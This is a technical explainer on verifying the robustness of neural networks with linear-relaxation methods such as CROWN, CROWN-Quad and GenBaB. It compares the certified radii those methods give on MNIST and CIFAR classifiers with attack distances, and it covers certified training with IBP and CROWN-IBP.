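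When the range crosses zero, the upper line lies above the curve to the right of zero because the curve is concave there and the line is tangent to it. To the left of zero, the curve is convex, so it lies below the chord from the left end point to (0, σ(0)), and this chord lies below the line.

The tangent point of the upper line satisfies

(σ(d) − σ(l))/(d − l) = σ′(d),

meaning that the line from the left end point to d has the same slope as the curve at d. CROWN finds d by binary search. If the curve at a trial point is steeper than the line from the left end point, the tangent point is further right. If the curve is flatter, it is further left.

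The search returns only an approximation of the tangent point d. CROWN draws the upper line through the left end point with slope σ′(d). If d is slightly too close to zero, the line is slightly too steep and stays above the curve, but if d is slightly too far from zero, the line is too flat and cuts through the curve, which invalidates the proof. The same is true of the lower line, so a careful implementation rounds both tangent points towards zero.

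If the upper line's tangent point lies beyond u, CROWN uses the chord between the two end points instead. The chord is a valid upper bound because the slope from the left end point to the curve keeps rising until the tangent point, so the curve cannot rise above the chord before u. Likewise, CROWN uses the chord as the lower line if that line's tangent point lies to the left of l.

### Tanh between −1 and 2

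Suppose a tanh neuron has l = −1 and u = 2. The chord between the curve's endpoints is neither an upper nor a lower bound. At y = 0 the chord is at −0.186, below the curve's 0, and at y = −0.9 it is at −0.704, above the curve's −0.716.

The upper line touches the curve near 0.458, with a slope of about 0.816, and the lower line touches it near −0.77, with a slope of about 0.582:

0.5816y − 0.1991 ≤ tanh(y) ≤ 0.8162y + 0.0546.

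| y | Lower line | tanh(y) | Upper line |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.781 | −0.762 | −0.762 |
| 0 | −0.199 | 0 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.964 | 1.687 |

Each line is exact at one end. At the other end, the lower line is 0.019 too low, but the upper line is 0.723 too high and well above 1, which tanh never reaches. If this neuron has a negative weight in the margin and y is 2 at the worst point of the ball, interval arithmetic gives a better bound on the neuron's term.

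If l were −0.5 instead, the lower line's tangent point, −0.77, would be outside the range, so the chord would become the lower line, with a slope of 0.570. The chord is exact at y = −0.5, where the tangent line would be 0.028 too low.

Unlike a stable ReLU, every tanh neuron adds some error, because tanh has no straight stretch. The error shrinks quickly as the range narrows.

Other valid lines exist, and none is best for every network. DeepPoly treats ReLU as CROWN-Ada does but uses different lines for tanh and the sigmoid. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, compared the two verifiers on 100 MNIST images at fixed radii. CROWN verified more images than DeepPoly on a sigmoid network with six layers of 200 neurons (63 versus 43), but fewer on a tanh network with six layers of 100 neurons (18 versus 38).

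### Parabolas instead of lines

CROWN-Quad adds a term ηy² to the bounds on the activation function, so that a parabola can replace a line. Zhang and colleagues do not give a formula for the parabola they use below an unstable ReLU. One valid choice is

y(y − l)/(u − l).

The parabola meets the ReLU at l, 0 and u and lies below it everywhere else in the range. The area between the two is (u² − u·|l| + l²)/6. With l = −1 and u = 1, this is 1/6, compared with 1/2 for the best line. But with l = −3 and u = 1, the parabola leaves an area of 7/6, while the line y = 0 leaves 1/2. Among convex parabolas, this one leaves the least area when neither u nor |l| is more than twice the other. Otherwise, a straight line leaves less.

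Even a lopsided neuron can benefit, though, because area is an imperfect guide. Recall the network

h = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2 − 1)

on the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1, where CROWN-Ada proves a minimum of −1.5 and Fast-Lin −1.25. With the parabola below the first ReLU and the usual upper line on the second, the lower function is

((x1 + x2)² + 2x1 + 4x2)/4.

Its minimum in the ball is −0.75, the same as the best possible lower line gives. The minimum occurs at (0, −1), where the first neuron's input is 0 and the parabola's slope is 1/4. The best line has the same slope, so no search over slopes was necessary.

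On a two-layer network, a convex CROWN-Quad bound cannot be tighter than the LP bound, because the lower edges of the LP's triangle are the ReLU itself and the parabola lies on or below them.

### Convexity and projected gradient descent

CROWN-Quad bounds the margin from below by minimizing the quadratic function over the ball. This problem is convex if every squared term has a non-negative coefficient, so a neuron with a positive weight in the margin can have a convex parabola as its lower bound. For a neuron with a negative weight, CROWN-Quad keeps the linear upper bound.

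A parabola could also fit the ReLU more closely from above. With l = −1 and u = 1, for example, (y + 1)²/4 is a valid upper bound and is tighter than the line (y + 1)/2. But a negative weight turns the parabola upside down, and the minimisation problem may then have several local minima.

Even the convex problem has no general closed-form solution. A linear function over an ℓ∞ ball is always lowest at a corner, and the dual-norm calculation gives that minimum directly, but the minimum in the example above is in the middle of an edge. Zhang and colleagues use projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a step downhill and moves the point back into the ball if it leaves. A line search shortens each step until the function decreases enough. They report that the method usually converges within a few iterations.

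Stopping the minimization early can give a value above the true minimum, which is not a valid lower bound. At the corner (−1, −1), for example, the quadratic function is −0.5, while its true minimum is −0.75. α-CROWN's gradient steps on the slopes don't carry this risk. Because the quadratic is convex, its tangent plane at any point lies below it, so the dual-norm calculation on that plane gives a valid lower bound. The tangent plane at (−1, −1) gives −1.5, and the one at the minimizer gives the exact minimum, −0.75.

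Anyone implementing CROWN-Quad should also rederive the linear part of the quadratic function. The formula in the paper's appendix omits a multiplication by the layer's weights and counts the slopes' contribution twice.

The quadratic function depends directly on the input x in a two-layer network, but on the outputs of an earlier hidden layer in a deeper one. Replacing those outputs with parabolas as well would produce fourth powers, so Zhang and colleagues suggest minimising over the numerical ranges of that layer's outputs instead, although this brings back the weakness of interval arithmetic.

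The paper reports results for CROWN-Quad only on small two-layer networks, where Reluplex can compute the exact radius. Zhang and colleagues say CROWN-Quad and CROWN-Ada gave the largest certified radii on these networks. This can only mean the largest among the fast methods, since the LP is at least as tight as either. The results appear in a bar chart without printed values, and the appendix gives no numbers for CROWN-Quad, so the size of its advantage is unclear.

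### Radii for the four activation functions

Zhang and colleagues trained separate networks with tanh, sigmoid and arctan, tuning the learning rate and weight decay until they were about as accurate as the ReLU networks. On CIFAR, the sigmoid networks remained much less accurate, so the paper omits them. The table gives average certified radii for random rival classes, with seconds per image in brackets.

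| Network and norm | ReLU | tanh | sigmoid | arctan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 3 × [1024], ℓ∞ | 0.0258 (1.37) | 0.0118 (1.78) | 0.0212 (1.76) | 0.0136 (1.77) |
| MNIST 3 × [1024], ℓ2 | 0.508 (1.26) | 0.273 (1.76) | 0.445 (1.61) | 0.303 (1.75) |
| MNIST 3 × [1024], ℓ1 | 3.00 (1.25) | 2.48 (1.61) | 2.94 (1.68) | 2.33 (1.70) |
| CIFAR 6 × [2048], ℓ∞ | 0.00114 (49.3) | 0.00055 (59.7) | – | 0.00055 (58.0) |
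| CIFAR 6 × [2048], ℓ2 | 0.0525 (71.5) | 0.0254 (84.2) | – | 0.0252 (83.1) |
| CIFAR 6 × [2048], ℓ1 | 0.912 (71.6) | 0.441 (89.8) | – | 0.462 (83.8) |

The paper puts the extra time for functions other than ReLU at about 20%. That fits the CIFAR network, where the increase is 16 to 25%, but on MNIST it is 28 to 40%.

ReLU has the largest certified radius in every row, but this does not show that ReLU networks are more robust, because the gap between the certified and exact radius can differ between activation functions. On the MNIST ReLU network, attacks succeeded at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.148, nearly six times the certified radius. The paper reports no attacks on the other networks, so their exact radii have no known upper bound. The tanh network could be more robust than the ReLU network and still have a smaller certified radius, since each of its neurons loosens the bound.

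The networks also have different weights, and training can affect the radius far more than the activation function does. The documentation of CROWN's code, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *CROWN*, gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.219 for an adversarially trained 3 × [1024] ReLU network and 0.028 for an ordinarily trained one, both with the least likely class as the target.

The ranking also changes with depth. The four-layer sigmoid network for MNIST probably has an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0202, about twice the 0.00997 of the four-layer ReLU network. The layer count is uncertain because the appendix prints the three-layer MNIST figures for tanh, sigmoid and arctan under the label 4 × [1024]. The appendix's labels are probably one too high, since they run from three to five layers, while the code's documentation lists MNIST models with two to four. If the labels are right, the four-layer sigmoid network's radius is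 0.0212, which is still larger than the ReLU network's.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that another 2018 method, by Dvijotham and colleagues, also handles general activation functions. They say this method, which is based on Lagrangian duality, sacrifices bound quality for scalability.

### From stacked layers to any computation graph

The published version of CROWN handles only a plain stack of layers. Many networks have shortcuts that skip layers, or operations that multiply two neurons together. Researchers extended CROWN to recurrent networks and Transformers, but each extension needed its own derivation and code. Xu, Shi and colleagues replaced this manual work with one general algorithm, released as the library auto_LiRPA, in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020).

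The algorithm treats a network as a graph in which each node is an operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a tanh. Each type of operation needs a rule that turns a linear bound in terms of its output into a linear bound in terms of its inputs. The algorithm starts at the output with a coefficient of 1 and works backwards. If several later operations use the same node, it adds up the coefficients from all of them before processing that node. Xu and colleagues prove that the resulting bounds are valid on any graph without cycles.

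Adding the coefficients before moving on lets shared terms cancel. Suppose a shortcut produces the output h − tanh(h), with h between −1 and 2. The direct path contributes the coefficient 1, and the tanh, with its upper line from the earlier example, contributes −0.8162. The lower bound is therefore 0.1838h − 0.0546. Its smallest value is −0.238, at h = −1, which is also the true minimum of the output, whereas interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −1.964.

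The library can also work forwards, carrying a linear function of the input from node to node. It can handle perturbations other than pixel changes, and Xu and colleagues used it to bound the effects of replacing words in a sentence with synonyms and of changing the network's weights. Because the bounds are differentiable, training can improve them directly. The team used this to train certifiably robust versions of large image architectures such as DenseNet and ResNeXt.

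Operations with two inputs are bounded by planes instead of lines. For a product xy, with x ≥ a and y ≥ b, the inequality (x − a)(y − b) ≥ 0 gives the lower plane bx + ay − ab. The upper limits of x and y give a second lower plane in the same way. If both inputs range from −1 to 1, the two planes are −x − y − 1 and x + y − 1, and each has a minimum of −3. Their average is the constant −1, which is the true minimum of the product. Any weighted average of the two planes is also a valid lower bound, so Shi and colleagues let the verifier adjust the weights, much as α-CROWN adjusts slopes.

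### Splitting neurons that are never linear

Branch and bound can split a ReLU's input range at 0, which makes the function linear on each side. Tanh is still curved after any split, but shorter ranges allow linear bounds that are closer to the curve, and the best place to split is often not 0.

In the earlier example, the area between the two lines on [−1, 2] is about 1.11. With each free tangent drawn at the midpoint of its piece, splitting the range at 0 reduces the total area to 0.64. Splitting at the middle, 0.5, reduces it to 0.35, and the best split, near 0.87, reduces it to 0.25.

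GenBaB, the method of Shi and colleagues, uses this area to choose its splits. Before verification, it computes the best split for a grid of values of l and u and stores the results in a lookup table. Building the table took about 50 seconds for the sigmoid and about 12 minutes for a Transformer. An imprecise entry does not invalidate the proof, since every split is valid.

GenBaB also has to decide which neuron to split. For each candidate, it directly substitutes the linear bounds on each neuron that it stored during the first pass to estimate how much the split would raise the final bound, because a full backward pass for every candidate would take too long.

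Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255. They kept up to 100 images per network that plain CROWN could not verify and that an attack could not break. The comparison is with the same verifier, including optimised lines, but without splitting:

| Network | Verified without splitting | Verified with GenBaB |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4 layers of 100 | 28 | 58 |
| Tanh, 4 layers of 100 | 25 | 49 |
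| Tanh, 6 layers of 100 | 6 | 10 |
| Sine, 4 layers of 100 | 4 | 60 |
| GeLU, 4 layers of 100 | 44 | 82 |

Most of the gain on the sine network comes from choosing the right neurons. A simpler rule that always splits in the middle verified 9 images, the new selection rule raised this to 56, and the precomputed split points added 4 more. On the sigmoid network, they added only one.

On small vision Transformers, GenBaB verified between 49 and 72 images, while the verifier without splitting verified at most 11. Most of this improvement came from ordinary ReLU splitting. These networks also contain ReLUs, and splitting only those verified all but one or two of the images on each network.

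A test from power-grid control used more of the method's generality because its constraints involve sines, squares and products. A network outputs an operating plan for power plants, and the verifier checks whether the plan satisfies these physical constraints. An attack found a violation in one of the 23 cases. GenBaB verified the other 22, compared with 16 without splitting and at most 21 with ReLU splitting alone.

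GenBaB became part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the international neural network verification competition in 2023 and 2024. GenBaB's adjustable lines for sine and GeLU still had to be derived separately, a problem that the 2026 work on shifting-based relaxations addresses.

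## The certified radii reported and how to read them

The Fast-Lin and CROWN papers summarise each experiment by its average certified radius. On the CIFAR 7 × [1024] network, for example, CROWN-Ada certifies an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.00169, while attacks find adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.0218. Readers need to know something about the networks, the test images and the pixel scale to interpret these numbers.

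### Networks, images and rival classes

Weng and colleagues trained fully connected networks of two to four layers for MNIST and five to seven layers for CIFAR. For each size, they tried five learning rates and five strengths of weight decay and kept the network with the best validation accuracy, so the results cover one ordinarily trained network per size.

In the notation m × [n], m includes the output layer, so the network has m − 1 hidden layers of n neurons each. The example in the documentation of CROWN's code, as copied at Ecosyste.ms, lists three hidden layers for a "4-layer" network. MNIST 4 × [1024] therefore has 3,072 hidden neurons, and CIFAR 7 × [1024] has 6,144. An appendix to the Fast-Lin paper gives 4,096 hidden neurons for the four-layer network, which contradicts the paper's definition of an m-layer network as having m − 1 hidden layers.

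Each average is over 100 test images, excluding those the network misclassifies. In a sample log in the code's documentation, 96 images remain. Fewer probably remain on CIFAR, where fully connected networks make far more mistakes. A network that is often wrong can therefore still have a large average radius.

The average can also hide large differences between images. If half the images had a radius of 0.040 and half had 0.004, the average would be 0.022, about Fast-Lin's figure for MNIST 3 × [1024]. The papers' tables give no measure of spread.

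Weng and colleagues computed radii against three kinds of target class: the runner-up (the class with the second-highest score), a random class and the least likely class. Their main results use random targets, but someone relying on the classifier needs the untargeted radius, which holds against all classes. On MNIST 3 × [1024], Fast-Lin's average ℓ∞ radius is 0.0222 for random targets and 0.0181 untargeted. On CIFAR 5 × [2048], the radii are 0.00170 and 0.00136. The random-target radius is about a quarter larger in both cases. The runner-up radii, 0.0183 and 0.00137, are almost equal to the untargeted ones.

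Zhang and colleagues reused the same ReLU networks, test images and random rivals for CROWN, so the two methods' averages are directly comparable.

Weng and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner attack to find upper bounds on the exact radius in ℓ2 and ℓ∞. This attack uses optimisation to search for the smallest change that makes the network predict the rival class. For ℓ1 they used EAD, which penalises a mixture of the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the change. They ran Carlini–Wagner for 3,000 iterations and EAD for 2,000. They also tried a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack, but Carlini–Wagner usually found smaller ℓ∞ changes.

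The MNIST data loader, *setup_mnist.py* (Carlini, 2016), divides each 8-bit pixel value by 255 and subtracts 0.5, so pixels run from −0.5 to 0.5. The loader is in the authors' later repository, *RecurJac and CROWN*, which also links to the trained networks from both papers. The conversions below assume that CIFAR pixels also span a range of 1.

### The radii on large networks

The table gives average radii for random rival classes. The last column divides the attack distance by CROWN-Ada's radius.

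| Network | Norm | Fast-Lin | CROWN-Ada | Gain | Attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2 × [1024] | ℓ∞ | 0.0308 | 0.0335 | 9% | 0.1291 | 3.9 |
| | ℓ2 | 0.633 | 0.685 | 8% | 1.878 | 2.7 |
| | ℓ1 | 3.88 | 4.18 | 8% | 17.26 | 4.1 |
| MNIST 3 × [1024] | ℓ∞ | 0.0222 | 0.0258 | 16% | 0.1484 | 5.8 |
| | ℓ2 | 0.439 | 0.508 | 16% | 2.039 | 4.0 |
| | ℓ1 | 2.60 | 3.00 | 16% | 17.80 | 5.9 |
| MNIST 4 × [1024] | ℓ∞ | 0.00823 | 0.00997 | 21% | 0.1303 | 13.1 |
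| | ℓ2 | 0.189 | 0.228 | 21% | 1.892 | 8.3 |
| | ℓ1 | 1.58 | 1.88 | 19% | 17.20 | 9.1 |
| CIFAR 5 × [2048] | ℓ∞ | 0.00170 | 0.00212 | 25% | 0.0235 | 11.1 |
| | ℓ2 | 0.0765 | 0.0953 | 24% | 0.950 | 10.0 |
| | ℓ1 | 1.19 | 1.47 | 24% | 21.64 | 14.7 |
| CIFAR 6 × [2048] | ℓ∞ | 0.00090 | 0.00114 | 27% | 0.0187 | 16.4 |
| | ℓ2 | 0.0413 | 0.0525 | 27% | 0.764 | 14.6 |
| | ℓ1 | 0.722 | 0.912 | 26% | 17.16 | 18.8 |
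| CIFAR 7 × [1024] | ℓ∞ | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 26% | 0.0218 | 12.9 |
| | ℓ2 | 0.0594 | 0.0750 | 26% | 0.973 | 13.0 |
| | ℓ1 | 0.865 | 1.09 | 26% | 22.18 | 20.3 |

CROWN-Ada's advantage over Fast-Lin grows from about 8% with two layers to 26–27% with six or seven. This fits how the method works, because better lines in one layer narrow the pre-activation bounds in the next, and the improvement compounds. Some of the growth may come from the change of dataset rather than depth, since the MNIST networks have at most four layers and the CIFAR networks at least five. Within MNIST, though, the gain more than doubles between two and four layers.

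The choice of rival class hardly affects the gain. The gain ranges from 8% to 28% across all three kinds of rival and is largest for the least likely class on CIFAR 6 × [2048].

### Certificates smaller than one grey level

On a scale with a range of 1, neighbouring 8-bit grey levels are 1/255 apart, or about 0.0039. CROWN-Ada's average ℓ∞ radius on CIFAR is at most 0.00212, just over half a level. An ℓ∞ ball of that size around an 8-bit image contains no other 8-bit image, so the certificate covers no altered image that could be saved as an ordinary 8-bit file. It still covers smaller changes made after the file is decoded, such as by resizing.

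The certified changes are larger on MNIST, where CROWN-Ada's ℓ∞ radius is about 8.6 grey levels on the two-layer network and 2.5 on the four-layer one. The attacks needed an average of 33 levels on the four-layer network and 5.6 on the CIFAR 7 × [1024] network.

The ℓ2 and ℓ1 certificates on CIFAR do cover some changes of whole grey levels. An ℓ2 radius of 0.075 is about 19 grey levels. It allows one colour value to change by 19 levels, or 365 of the image's 3,072 colour values to change by one level each. It does not cover a change of one level to all 3,072 values, which has an ℓ2 norm of about 55 levels.

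### The gap between certificates and attacks

In ℓ∞, attacks on MNIST 4 × [1024] and CIFAR 7 × [1024] succeed at about 13 times the radius certified by CROWN-Ada and 16 times that certified by Fast-Lin. Two patterns suggest that most of this gap comes from loose certificates rather than from attacks missing smaller adversarial perturbations, though the ratio alone can't distinguish the two.

One pattern appears when the rival class changes. On CIFAR 7 × [1024], the averages in ℓ∞ are:

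| Rival class | CROWN-Ada | Attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.00148 | 0.0102 | 6.9 |
| Random | 0.00169 | 0.0218 | 12.9 |
| Least likely | 0.00179 | 0.0333 | 18.6 |

The attack distance more than triples from the runner-up to the least likely class, while the certified radius rises by only 21%. Linear relaxation offers a simpler explanation for this gap than weaker attacks on difficult targets, though attacks may well be somewhat weaker there too. As the ball widens, more neurons become unstable and their ranges grow, so the proven margin falls faster and faster. The larger starting margin against an unlikely class therefore adds little to the radius. If the certificate were instead a fixed fraction of the exact radius, the exact radius would also rise by 21%, and the attack would have to overshoot nearly three times as badly on the least likely class as on the runner-up.

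The same effect makes the gap between attacks and certified radii look smaller for untargeted robustness. On CIFAR 5 × [2048], untargeted attacks succeed at a distortion of 0.0095, which is 7 times Fast-Lin's untargeted radius, while the ratio for randomly chosen target classes is 14.

The certified radius also shrinks with depth. On MNIST, CROWN-Ada's ℓ∞ radius falls by more than two thirds between two and four layers, from 0.0335 to 0.00997, while the attack distance stays at 0.13. The attack results give no evidence that the deeper network has closer adversarial examples, though the attack may have missed some.

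Comparisons with exact solutions on tiny networks also support this reading. CLEVER's uncertified estimates provide weaker support. They are 0.0793 for MNIST 4 × [1024] and 0.0112 for CIFAR 7 × [1024], between six and eight times CROWN-Ada's radii.

### How relaxation error accumulates with depth

Certified radii can shrink as layers are added even when the exact radius stays the same, as in a network that passes its input through unchanged. Let the input be a single number x, with x = 0 as the original input. Each hidden layer has two neurons, which compute ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v). In the first layer v is x, and in later layers v is the difference between the previous layer's two outputs. Since ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v) = v, every layer preserves x. If the margin is 1 plus the difference between the last hidden layer's two outputs, it equals 1 + x, and the exact radius is 1 at any depth.

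Suppose the pre-activation bounds place v between −R and R. Both neurons are then unstable with slope 1/2, and Fast-Lin's lower bound on the difference is

v/2 − (−v + R)/2 = v − R/2.

The true difference is v, so this layer adds an error of R/2. The upper bound has the same error in the other direction. The next layer therefore starts with a wider R and adds a larger error. Starting from R = ε, the range grows to 1.5ε after one hidden layer, 2.25ε after two and 3.375ε after three. Fast-Lin certifies radii of 0.667, 0.444 and 0.296 respectively, so each layer reduces the certified radius by one third.

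The example isolates how error accumulates and is not a fair comparison of the methods. Interval arithmetic is exact on it. CROWN-Ada does worse than Fast-Lin, certifying radii of only 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, because it uses a lower bound with slope 1 when u = |l|. A lower bound with slope 0 would be exact.

In trained networks, the wider bounds also make more neurons look unstable, which adds to the error. The error depends on the number of neurons as well as the number of layers. This may be why CIFAR 6 × [2048] has a smaller certified radius than the deeper but narrower 7 × [1024], although the two networks also have different weights.

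The radii shrink less with depth in ℓ1 than in the other norms. On MNIST, Fast-Lin's radius falls by a factor of 3.7 in ℓ∞, 3.4 in ℓ2 and 2.5 in ℓ1 between the two-layer and four-layer networks.

### Networks trained with defences

Weng and colleagues also applied Fast-Lin to MNIST networks trained with two defences. Defensive distillation trains a second network to reproduce a first network's class probabilities, softened with a "temperature" setting, here 100. Adversarial training used examples created by ten steps of PGD within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. The table gives Fast-Lin's average ℓ∞ radii.

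| Network and rival class | Undefended | Distillation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × [1024], runner-up | 0.0183 | 0.0272 | 0.147 |
| 3 × [1024], random | 0.0221 | 0.0383 | 0.173 |
| 3 × [1024], least likely | 0.0243 | 0.0497 | 0.201 |
| 4 × [1024], runner-up | 0.0072 | 0.0156 | 0.096 |
| 4 × [1024], random | 0.0082 | 0.0205 | 0.112 |
| 4 × [1024], least likely | 0.0090 | 0.0237 | 0.129 |

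When the rival class is chosen at random, adversarial training multiplies the certified radius by 8 on the three-layer network and by 14 on the four-layer one. Test accuracy falls slightly, from 98.5% to 97.3% with three layers and from 98.6% to 98.1% with four. Distillation multiplies the radius by only 1.7 with three layers and 2.5 with four.

Larger scores do not explain the gain from distillation. Multiplying all of a network's scores by the same positive number also multiplies Fast-Lin's bounds on the margin by that number, so the certified radius stays the same. Inflated scores can, however, make gradient-based attacks fail, because the network's class probabilities then barely respond to small changes in the input.

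A certified radius can be larger because the exact radius has grown or because the network has become easier to verify. Attack distances for the defended networks would help to separate these causes, but the paper's comparison of defences contains only certified radii.

Fast-Lin's radii on these networks fall well short of the 0.3 target, although Weng and colleagues describe them as "close to the desired robustness guarantee". For random target classes, the radius is 0.173 on the three-layer network (58% of the target) and 0.112 on the four-layer one (37%). The largest Fast-Lin radius in the table, 0.201 for the least likely class on the three-layer network, is two thirds of the target. A guarantee that the network keeps its decision must also cover the runner-up class, so the average untargeted radius can't exceed 0.147 with three layers or 0.096 with four, about a half and a third of the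 target. CROWN-Ada raises the least-likely radius for three layers to 0.219, which is still well below 0.3.

In adversarial training, 0.3 is the maximum perturbation size allowed for the training attack, not a guaranteed radius. The network learned to resist the examples that PGD found, but other examples that fool it may exist within the same ball.

### Training for the certificate

The networks in the experiments so far were trained without the verifier. Certified training makes the verifier's bound part of the training objective. For each training image, it computes a lower bound on the margin against each rival class over a ball of chosen radius, then calculates the usual training loss as if every margin equaled its bound. No input in the ball can have a higher loss, because its margins are at least as large. The bounds are differentiable in the weights almost everywhere, so gradient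 descent can reduce this loss. Adversarial training reduces the loss only at the points its attack finds.

Wong and Kolter trained networks this way with the bound that matches Fast-Lin's. *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (Gowal et al., 2019) instead used interval arithmetic, a technique known as interval bound propagation (IBP). *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) combined IBP with CROWN in a method called CROWN-IBP.

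CROWN-IBP first passes intervals forward through the network to bound the pre-activations of all hidden neurons. It then runs CROWN's backward substitution once, from the margins to the input. This avoids the part of Fast-Lin and CROWN that takes the most computation, a separate backward pass for every hidden layer with one row per neuron. With ten classes, CROWN-IBP's backward pass has at most ten rows, so each matrix product needs about a hundredth of the multiplications it would need in a pass for a layer of 1,024 neurons.

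Results for certified training usually take the form of a verified error: the share of test images that the network misclassifies or that the verifier cannot certify at a fixed radius. Unlike an average radius, this figure includes the network's mistakes, and it counts each image as either safe or not safe at the radius in question. The verified errors in ℓ∞ were:

| Training method | MNIST, radius 0.3 | CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 |
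|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result cited by Gowal and colleagues | 19.32% | 78.22% |
| IBP | 8.05% | 67.96% |
| CROWN-IBP | 7.02% | 66.94% |

With CROWN-IBP, the verifier certifies about 93% of all MNIST test images at a radius of 0.3. Fast-Lin's average certified radius on the adversarially trained three-layer network was only 0.173, which excluded misclassified images. The network architectures also differ, so not all of the improvement is due to the training objective.

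On CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP certifies 33% of test images at a radius of 8/255, or 0.031, which is nearly 19 times CROWN-Ada's average radius on CIFAR 7 × [1024]. A better verifier could not have produced such a result on that network, because attacks targeting randomly chosen rival classes already succeed there at an average radius of 0.0218, so the network itself had to change. Even with certified training, two thirds of the test images still have no certificate at 8/255.

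CROWN-IBP improves on plain intervals by only about one percentage point in both columns. The gap is much larger at the smaller CIFAR-10 radius of 2/255, where CROWN-IBP reduced the verified error from 55.88% to 46.03%. This is probably because a small ball leaves fewer neurons unstable, so linear bounds stay fairly tight, while interval arithmetic still does not account for the inputs that neurons share.

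IBP succeeds because a network trained with interval bounds adapts to them, even though interval arithmetic gives very loose bounds on ordinarily trained deep networks. Gradient descent can find weights for which the neurons' worst cases rarely conflict, and the interval bounds are fairly tight for those weights. A bound's looseness on an ordinary network is therefore a poor guide to how useful it will be in training.

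In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2022), Jovanović and colleagues found that training with tighter relaxations often led to worse certified accuracy than training with intervals. They traced this to two properties other than tightness, both of which favor intervals: whether the bound changes continuously with the weights, and how sensitive it is to changes in them.

CROWN-Ada's area rule is discontinuous. For a neuron whose output has weight 1 in the margin and whose input ranges from −1 to u, the rule sets the lower line's slope to 1 when u is 1, so the line reaches −1 at the left end of the range. When u is 0.99, the slope is 0 and the line stays at 0. A tiny change in the weights can thus shift the bound by as much as 1, and the gradient on either side does not reflect the jump. Fast-Lin's slope, u/(u − l), varies smoothly, so it avoids this discontinuity, but it may still be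 excessively sensitive.

Tighter bounds can cause difficulty only during training, and even then they are not always harmful. CROWN-IBP trains with tighter bounds than IBP and outperforms it. After training, a tighter valid bound can only help, and a user can certify an interval-trained network with any verifier that handles its architecture.

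## Speed and tightness compared with Reluplex and linear programming

Weng and colleagues report in their abstract that Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip are more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex on small networks and 33 to 14,000 times faster than linear programming on larger ones, with certified radii within 35% of those from linear programming. The measurements are sound, but the factor of 14,000 comes from a network with 40 hidden neurons, and the comparison with Reluplex is between methods that compute a lower bound and one that computes an exact answer.

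### The baselines and the test machine

The experiments compare the fast methods with three slower ones:

- Reluplex finds the exact radius.
- LP-Full applies the triangle relaxation and solves linear programs for every hidden neuron, layer by layer, before it bounds the margin.
- LP solves a linear program only for the margin and takes the hidden neurons' bounds from Fast-Lin.

All methods ran on a single thread of a 2.0 GHz Intel Xeon processor. The LP methods used Gurobi, a highly optimised commercial solver, while Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip were Python programs. Weng and colleagues also switched off automatic parallelisation in their own code. The set-up therefore probably does not exaggerate Fast-Lin's advantage over linear programming.

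### Toy networks with a known exact radius

Reluplex finished in reasonable time only on MNIST networks with 20 neurons per hidden layer. The table gives average ℓ∞ radii, with the time per image in brackets.

| Network and rival class | Fast-Lin | LP | LP-Full | Reluplex (exact) | Exact ÷ Fast-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × [20], runner-up | 0.0191 (3.1 ms) | 0.0197 (217 ms) | 0.0197 (1.7 s) | 0.0415 (134 s) | 2.2 |
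| 2 × [20], random | 0.0309 (3.3 ms) | 0.0319 (234 ms) | 0.0319 (1.9 s) | 0.0777 (38 s) | 2.5 |
| 2 × [20], least likely | 0.0448 (3.4 ms) | 0.0462 (250 ms) | 0.0462 (2.0 s) | 0.1171 (360 s) | 2.6 |
| 3 × [20], runner-up | 0.0158 (5.6 ms) | 0.0168 (253 ms) | 0.0171 (6.1 s) | 0.0423 (4.7 h) | 2.7 |
| 3 × [20], random | 0.0229 (6.1 ms) | 0.0241 (291 ms) | 0.0246 (7.2 s) | 0.0682 (11.6 h) | 3.0 |
| 3 × [20], least likely | 0.0304 (6.6 ms) | 0.0319 (307 ms) | 0.0326 (7.3 s) | 0.1045 (12.6 h) | 3.4 |

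Fast-Lin's radii are about 3% smaller than LP-Full's with two layers and about 7% smaller with three. The paper describes the gap to the exact radius as a factor of two to three, which fits every row except the last.

The third layer adds only 20 neurons. With a randomly chosen rival class, it doubles Fast-Lin's running time and nearly quadruples LP-Full's, but it increases Reluplex's by a factor of about 1,100, from 38 seconds to 11.6 hours.

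LP and LP-Full give the same result on the two-layer network in ℓ∞ because the network has only one hidden layer, and the dual-norm calculation already gives the exact range of each neuron in it. LP-Full therefore has nothing to improve. The same reasoning applies to the other norms, yet the paper reports 0.756 for LP and 0.918 for LP-Full in ℓ2, and 4.27 and 4.68 in ℓ1, without explaining the difference. Something other than the hidden-layer bounds must have differed between the two methods in these norms, so the ℓ2 and ℓ1 comparisons with LP-Full are less reliable.

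The paper's "within 35%" figure depends on which LP method is the baseline. It comes from the toy networks in ℓ2, where Fast-Lin's radius on 3 × [20] is 34% smaller than LP-Full's but only 13% smaller than LP's.

### Larger networks

LP-Full and Reluplex were infeasible on every network with 1,024 or more neurons per layer, and LP was feasible only up to three layers. The table adds CROWN-Ada's results, which Zhang and colleagues obtained on the same networks and images. The radii are averages for randomly chosen rival classes, and the percentages are relative to LP's radius.

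| Network and norm | LP | Fast-Lin | Fast-Lin vs LP | CROWN-Ada vs LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2 × [1024], ℓ∞ | 0.0339 (20.8 s) | 0.0308 (156 ms) | −9% | −1% |
| MNIST 2 × [1024], ℓ2 | 0.752 (195 s) | 0.633 (128 ms) | −16% | −9% |
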